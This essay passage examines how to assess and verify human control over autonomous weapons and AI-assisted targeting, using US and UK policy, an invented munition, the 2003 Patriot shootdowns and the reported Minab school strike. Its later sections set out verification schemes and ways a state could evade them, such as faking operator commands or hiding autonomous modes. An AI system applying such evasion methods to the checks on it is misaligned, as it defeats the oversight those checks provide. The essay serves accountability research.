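The American procedure may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, requires an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

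The department does not appear to have published a revised version by early December, although it could have issued one without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available to outsiders. Congress should know more, because the defence secretary must notify its defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

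The memorandum orders faster adoption of AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy", but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition might be adequate for office software, but it is too loose for a weapon, because an army could meet it by noticing a mistaken strike and reprogramming the munition before the next strike.

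A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would protect American and allied forces if the update sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. His concern about testing is well founded, because a precise operator test takes hundreds of planted faults and a shortened schedule would probably cut that kind of work.

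Members of Congress have tried to influence the revision through the 2027 defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported in July that the House draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the issues in the more detailed Senate draft. It also described final passage of the proposed rules as uncertain. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards.

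### British policy and the AutoPractices toolkit

In the British approach, the form of human control depends on the context. According to The Cove, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules on military AI use the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while its wider policy refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under that policy, published in 2022, the involvement could be real-time supervision or limits that people set on how the system operates.

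Under this policy, a report writer has to describe the setting before judging the control, then explain why the control suits the setting. This fits well with recording required and actual control separately. But the policy is also open to abuse, because a ministry that already wants a weapon can call whatever human involvement there is appropriate for the context. An assessor can reduce this risk by stating what would count as inappropriate. For the invented munition, this might be any attack within 50 metres of a building that nobody has checked.

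The 2025 AutoPractices toolkit, from a project led by Ingvild Bode at the University of Southern Denmark, covers good practice in designing military AI, training people to work with it and using it, with the aim of preserving human agency in decisions about force. This makes it more useful for planning interviews than for assigning a level. For example, an assessor might ask an operator when they last rejected a proposed attack and how their superiors reacted. If the superiors complained about a wasted munition, that could explain some of the 12 planted faults that went unanswered.

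### What different readers need

These procedures mainly serve the officials who approve weapons. Other people have to make different decisions with the same findings:

| Reader | Decision | What they most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether to launch this mission | Current settings, age of the intelligence, what happens if the link fails, and how well this crew performed |
| Legal reviewer | Whether the weapon is lawful, and under what conditions | Target profile, known look-alikes, test data and the configuration tested |
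| Coalition partner | Whether to operate beside the weapon or allow it on their territory | Which functions are autonomous, whether friendly equipment could match the profile, and how to reach someone who can stop an attack |
| Public and parliament | Whether to accept the policy, and whom to hold responsible | Permitted uses, who authorises attacks, whether reviews took place, and the results of investigations |

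One document can't serve all readers equally well. A commander with ten minutes to decide doesn't need the formula for a confidence interval, but a legal reviewer may want the results of every trial. The best solution is to write one full record and extract shorter versions from it, so that the public summary and the commander's briefing don't contradict each other.

Secrecy limits how much of this the armed forces can share, sometimes for good reasons. An enemy who knew exactly which signals the invented munition reacts to could build better decoys. If they knew that it holds fire without a link, they would have a strong incentive to jam the link. Knowing the length of the veto window and the error rates could also help them. A coalition partner might receive these details under a secrecy agreement, but the public usually won't.

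Other facts would be much less useful to an enemy. Knowing that three officials had reviewed the munition, for example, would probably not help anyone defeat it. Yet a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system" (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

Partial disclosure can leave outsiders unsure what happened. The Pentagon once indicated that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review. The trade publication Breaking Defense observed that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that had met them had received a waiver. The first would suggest that the United States was not developing such weapons, while the second would mean it was developing them without the extra scrutiny.

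Congress now requires the Pentagon to report to it every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The law described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* also requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons, a description of the system and the waiver's duration. The Pentagon can put sensitive parts in a classified annex. These requirements let members of Congress check the procedure, but researchers and allied governments still can't compare one weapon with another.

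Secrecy also distorts scores that outsiders calculate. When public sources don't cover a dimension, Nayak and colleagues assign the lower score. This makes them more likely to find that documented operations lack meaningful human control, although they describe it as working against that finding. A secretive state with excellent control could receive the same score as a careless one. It would be better to mark the dimension "unknown" and leave its score blank.

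### Whether a common standard exists

The common standard that Kuptel and Williams called for in 2014 still doesn't seem to exist. Governments have instead added more phrases. Besides the American and British wording, there is NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", reported by The Cove, and "meaningful human control", which 42 states advocated in a joint statement in September 2025. Australia, which works closely with both Britain and the United States, was not among them.

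These phrases have no shared unit or scale. Suppose an American, a British and an Australian unit each bring a radar-hunting munition to the same operation. All three governments could truthfully describe the control as appropriate, even if one munition waits for approval, another allows a 15-second veto and the third can't be recalled. The report that the CCW experts adopted in September 2026 gives states a common list of things to consider, but not a way to express the result. The 2026 memorandum gave American officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, but other countries wouldn't have to use any methods they submitted.

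There is a reasonable case against a single international scale. Countries might argue for years over whether a veto counts as level 4 or level 6, and the scale they agreed on might suit missile defence but not submarines. A shared reporting form would be easier to agree on, because partners could exchange the same facts while disagreeing about how much control is enough. The form would need to state each function, who can affect it, until when, under what conditions, and how this is known.

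### A one-page report on the invented munition

The report below applies this to the invented munition. Every figure and requirement in it is invented. It assumes the unit has set the munition to attack even if the link fails.

#### Intended use

The munition is for finding and destroying enemy air-defence radars in farmland before an air raid. The unit plans to launch one munition with one warhead.

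#### Level of human control

| Function or limit | Link working | Link lost |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the kind of target | Engineers and analysts write the profile; the commander can refuse it until launch | Same |
| Choosing the radar | Munition | Munition |
| Stopping an attack | Operator, with 12 seconds to decide after delays | Nobody |
| Observe, Orient, Decide, Act (1 = person, 8 = computer) | 6, 7, 7, 4 | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
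| Area and time | 100 km², with a drift of up to 2 km; 60 minutes | Same |
| Sites examined before launch | 3 of 23 known sites, using intelligence 3 hours old | Same |
| Operators' performance | Stopped 31 of 50 planted faulty attacks (62%; 95% interval 48–74%) | Cannot intervene |
| Chance of an unstopped false attack, if no real radar is present and a stopped attack ends the mission | About 7%, but small tests leave 17% possible | About 18% if the link is lost throughout the search |

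#### Required control

| Ministry's requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| A person can stop every attack | Met with a link; not met without one |
| Operators stop at least 60% of faulty attacks | Not shown |
| Someone has examined every known site that might trigger an attack | Not met |

#### Recommendation

We recommend against launching with the present settings. We also recommend changing the lost-link rule so that the munition holds fire, examining the other 20 sites, counting the residents near all 23, and repeating the operator test with more crews. This report covers only the software version and crews tested, and a change to either requires a new assessment.

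Separate headings make it easier to see what a change would affect. If the army used the same munition against radars on warships, the assessor would have to rewrite the first heading, but the operator would still have 12 seconds and the munition would still choose the target. The assessor would also have to replace the entries for sites and test results, because a ship at sea has different surroundings and looks different on a screen. The ministry might also accept weaker control far from civilian shipping, which would change the requirements without giving the operator more power to stop an attack.

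## Checking a reported level against actual use

The one-page report on the invented munition could become false without anyone lying. A unit could update the software, change the settings and bring in new crews within a week, and the commander would still have the old report on file. An assessor therefore has to keep checking whether people use the weapon as the report describes.

### Changes that make a report out of date

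Six kinds of change are especially likely to cause trouble:

| Change | What it can make false | Sign to look for | When to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | Rate of false matches, image delay, behaviour without a link | Version number differs from the one in the report | Before the next use, if the update could affect a critical function or a limit on one |
| Changed mode | Who selects the target and who can stop the attack | Settings log; crews who name the wrong mode when asked | Before the next use, unless the report covered that mode |
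| Wider search area | Share of sites that someone has examined | Mission orders that don't match the approved map | Before launch, but a check of the new sites may be enough |
| Lost communications | The operator's veto | Number and length of link failures on recent flights | When failures become more frequent or longer than the report assumed |
| More targets per operator | Operators' test results | Duty rosters; attack announcements that overlap | Before the new arrangement starts, with a new operator test |
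| Pressure to approve quickly | Whether anyone really checks | Shorter decision times, fewer rejections, complaints about wasted munitions | As soon as crews start missing more planted faults |

A full assessment after every change would take so long that units might stop reporting changes. It is better for the original report to list which changes require reassessment and which part of the assessment to repeat for each.

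A change can also make one figure worse without changing the most prominent one. Suppose the commander doubles the invented munition's search area to 200 square kilometres, which contain 40 radar look-alikes instead of 20. The munition can search only 100 square kilometres in its hour of flight, so it still meets about 20 look-alikes, and the chance of a false match stays at roughly 18 per cent. But intelligence staff have examined three of 43 known sites instead of three of 23.

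Pressure is the hardest change to detect. If operators veto fewer attacks than they did last year, they may have stopped checking, or the munition may be making fewer mistakes. Planted faults can help distinguish the two. Crews who still stopped 62 per cent of faulty attacks, as in the original test, would stop seven or fewer out of 20 only about 1 per cent of the time. A result that low would be a good reason to reassess, but it wouldn't prove that the crews had got worse, because the original test was small and their true rate may have been lower than 62 per cent. If it had been 48 per cent all along, they would stop seven or fewer about 17 per cent of the time.

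Actual use can also expose situations that the report never covered. *Kirana Hills Strike* (Sharma, 2026) describes an apparent hit on a Pakistani site associated with nuclear weapons. General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian loitering munition may have struck the site by accident after running out of fuel while hunting for radars. The report on the invented munition has columns for a working link and a lost one, but no entry for what happens if the munition flies for an hour and finds nothing.

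### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Sharkey cited the Patriot, an American air-defence system, as a warning about vetoes that must be made quickly. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches by itself unless the operator intervenes. Crews therefore had the formal power to prevent a mistaken launch in either mode.

Early on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

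The Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado describes a Patriot crew with much less control than their equipment implied. The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They interrogated the aircraft electronically and got no reply, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to rely on a radio relay through another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world and were not limited to the threat from Iraq.

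The second case involved a misunderstanding about modes, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, the unit kept its launchers on standby so that they couldn't fire unexpectedly. When what seemed to be a ballistic missile appeared on the radar, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. This was an order to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode, so people controlled firing only while the launchers were on standby. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired.

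John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied how crews worked with the Patriot after the shootdowns. A general, who described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by 1 minute of panic", had asked for help with what he saw as their uncritical trust in the machine. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco identified two underlying problems. The army had automated control functions without working out what this left for people to do, and it had trained crews in routine drills rather than in judging when the system might be wrong. Crews could overrule the Patriot but had little basis for deciding when to do so.

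Better training alone might not have saved the Tornado, given the missing communications and the broad target profile. The crew also shouldn't be blamed too much for trusting the machine, since the army had taught them to trust it. The Defense Science Board made this point in its 2005 report on the Patriot, adding that largely automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks the system was designed for. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system was therefore operating in conditions very different from those it was designed for, even though its stated use had not changed.

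An assessor who wants to know how far to trust an announced attack needs the error rate per engagement. Hawley and colleagues counted only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Dividing the same two shootdowns by 41,000 sorties gives a rate of about one in 20,000, which can be falsely reassuring.

### The Minab school strike

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raises a different problem, because the disputed software helped staff choose targets and weapons but did not fire anything. The software, the Maven Smart System, was built by the American company Palantir and combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials acknowledged relying on it in the campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by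 AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

One of that day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles from a US airstrike killed 157 people there, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children, and Egypt Independent says Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

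The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Egypt Independent reported that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, received the initial findings in April. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the findings were still unreleased. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) states that a Pentagon investigation "found" that old intelligence and reliance on AI contributed. It would be more accurate to attribute this to press accounts of an unpublished investigation.

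#### What went wrong, according to press accounts

Most accounts agree that the military's information about the site was years old. The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and satellite images showed that walls and a separate entrance had since been added. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the building was on an American target list and that planners may have mistaken it for a military site.

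The accounts differ on why nobody caught the mistake:

- Human reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt it, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems didn't share information. This comes from a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
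- The targeting platform contained alerts about old intelligence, but officials ignored repeated warnings to check it again, for the sake of "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Maven recommended the site for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes attributes this account to Bloomberg's sources, who also said that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site.

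All four explanations could be partly true, but they point to different failures of control, and each would need a different remedy. If staff dismissed a visible alert, the problem was pressure or poor discipline. If the note was in a separate database, even a careful reviewer with plenty of time might have approved the strike. If staff trusted Maven too much, the problem was automation bias.

#### What is unknown about the software's role

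According to Outlook India, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That may be literally true. If a military database labelled the school as a base, software that repeated the label was working as designed. O'Connor cites former officials who say that the AI-supported systems largely performed as programmed. But designers decide whether a system may recommend a site based on old, unchecked intelligence, and whether staff can dismiss an alert with a click. Palantir's denial therefore leaves open whether a different design would have prevented the strike.

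It is also unclear what Claude, Anthropic's AI model, contributed. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) describes Maven as using Claude and other tools to generate and rank targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know exactly how the military had used the models, but he thought it had obeyed the principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web rightly objected that he couldn't know whether the military had obeyed that principle without knowing how it had used the models. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also said he believed that a person had made the final call, but this was his own assessment.

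If they are right, a cruise missile sent to a place that a person has approved counts as tightly controlled on almost any scale of autonomy, and Maven would be no higher than level 5 on Sheridan's scale. A report that covered only the weapon and the final approval might have been accurate on the morning of the strike, but it would have left out whether the person approving the target knew that it was a school.

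The pace of the campaign doesn't show how long people spent checking each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked in parallel, and officials had been developing some of the targets for years. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) also compares Minab with earlier American errors, such as a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. Militaries can make this kind of mistake without AI, but software might make it more common, because it can spread an old error through a target list before anyone has looked at it.

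To find out, an investigator would need this target's history: when it entered the database, whether it would have been on the first day's list without Maven, which alerts appeared, who dismissed them, and how long reviewers spent on it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides.

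### When nobody kept the record

Sometimes nobody can check a reported level because the necessary record doesn't exist. In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian unintentionally.

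Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the strike. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer meant. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not cover the technology used to select targets.

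The US agency that runs much of Maven has created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. A simple part of the remedy would be for staff to copy that label into the record of every strike, so that an investigator could at least tell which strikes to examine. Staff would also need to record the software version, the original recommendation and any changes people made to it. Without this information, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without the software.

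### Records that another country could check

A rival government has no reason to trust a military's own log, though the log may satisfy that military's investigators. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to check human control without making states reveal military secrets. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey chaired.

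They started from the problem of hidden modes. Once a remotely operated weapon can find, track and prioritise targets, making it fully autonomous might require only a software switch. They considered it virtually impossible to prove that no such option exists in the code, and thought states would reject the attempt as far too intrusive. They therefore wanted evidence, after an attack, that a person had directly controlled it. The scheme would work like this:

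1. The operator and commander carry physical keys that contain their identity codes. The weapon won't operate without them.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands it received, and video of the operator's hands and screen.
3. The state keeps the part of the recording that leads up to the commands to select and attack the target.
4. A device attached to the console stores a hash of that recording and the time of the attack command. They call it a "glass box" because anyone can inspect the design of its hardware and software.
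5. A second glass box on the weapon detects the shot, then stores its time and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends it the code from step 4, which links the weapon to that console.
6. Inspectors from an international organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the stored codes.
7. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for its recording and checks it against the hash. The command must also have come before the shot.

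A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash alone. The inspectors can therefore hold proof of what a recording contained without having seen it.

#### Forgery and secrecy

The scheme would make a recording very hard to alter afterwards, but it would be weaker against one that was false from the start. A state could let software choose the target while an operator sat at the console and pressed the button on cue. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a command was the action of a particular person. However, the state would have to prepare the deception before the shot and make the console's recording agree with the weapon's data, which is much harder than editing a video after a scandal.

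A state could also use weapons it never registered. Inspectors would find no glass box or code, so they would have to rely on wreckage, intelligence or witnesses to establish that the weapons existed. Gubrud and Altmann expected that a militarily significant programme would need large-scale testing that would be hard to hide. That assumption was probably safer in 2013, since developers can now do more of their testing in simulations.

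They argue that someone who stole the organisation's database would learn nothing useful, because it would contain only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the hashes, but each code also comes with a time stamp. A thief could learn when and how often a country's forces had fired, which might be valuable during a war. The organisation could reduce the risk by leaving the codes in the boxes until the fighting ended, but this would slow investigations.

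A failed link could cause false alarms. The console sends its code to the weapon immediately after the attack, so if the link were jammed at that moment, the code would be missing from the weapon's record even if a person had properly ordered the shot. Inspectors would need to treat a missing code as a reason to ask for the recording, not as proof of a violation.

The operator of the invented munition allows an attack by doing nothing for 15 seconds, so there is no command to record. A video might show someone studying the image carefully or someone who had stopped paying attention, and the munition would attack in both cases. Gubrud and Altmann would avoid this by requiring "an unmistakable, undeniable, affirmative action" from the operator, with an exception for defences against projectiles that arrive too fast for people to respond. Control by approval is easier to verify than control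 by veto, which is another reason to prefer it.

Even a genuine recording of a deliberate command shows only that a person gave it. If the operator at Minab had worked at such a console, the recording might have shown a careful person approving a target that the database listed as a base. Gubrud and Altmann recognised this problem and wanted commanders to have enough information to judge an attack without relying on a machine's assessment. Most modern targeting would fail this strict requirement.

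### Auditing the machine's own decisions

Tom Keeley's chapter in Williams and Scharre's book addresses how to find out why the machine proposed the attack. He suggested a process, which he called "decisional forensics", for tracing a system's internal decisions so that people can test it and hold someone accountable. The process depends on developers writing the machine's policy as explicit factors that support or oppose an action. An investigator can then feed in the recorded inputs and follow how each factor affected the result.

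Suppose the invented munition attacked a weather radar. An auditor might find that its policy gave a lot of weight to the signal's frequency and very little to its pulse pattern. Engineers could then correct the weights and rerun the same inputs. The Tornado inquiry shows how useful this can be, since investigators could identify the broad criteria that had made an aircraft look like a missile.

Keeley invented a technology for building such policies and heads the company behind it, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. A more serious limitation is that a neural network that recognises radars or vehicles may have millions of learned weights, and listing them doesn't explain a mistake in terms a commander can use. Developers could put an explicit policy on top of the network, but the audit would then show only that the policy acted correctly on the label "military radar", not why the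 network chose that label.

An audit is also useless if the weapon was running different software from the version the assessor examined. Inspectors could check this by comparing a hash of the installed program with a hash of the examined version. A match would rule out a secret update, as long as the inspectors could trust the device that read the program. It wouldn't rule out a hidden mode that was there from the beginning, so testers would still need to look for one, for example by cutting the link and giving the weapon something to attack.

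More recent research on verification mostly concerns large AI models in data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), examined how states could check one another's use of thousands of advanced chips. They identified six approaches, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, and cautioned that much of the technology still needed to be built or tested. The chip-based methods would be hard to apply to a munition with one small processor. They might suit software like Maven better, but a military would be very reluctant to allow a rival's monitoring device in its targeting network during a war.

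Whistleblowers and outside investigators can provide evidence whatever chip a system uses. The Associated Press used video, open-source information, human rights reports and interviews to reconstruct the attack on the school in Minab, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such evidence can often show what a missile hit and sometimes who fired it, but not how long a reviewer looked at the target or which warnings appeared on the screen. The public still depends on unnamed officials for those details in the Minab case.
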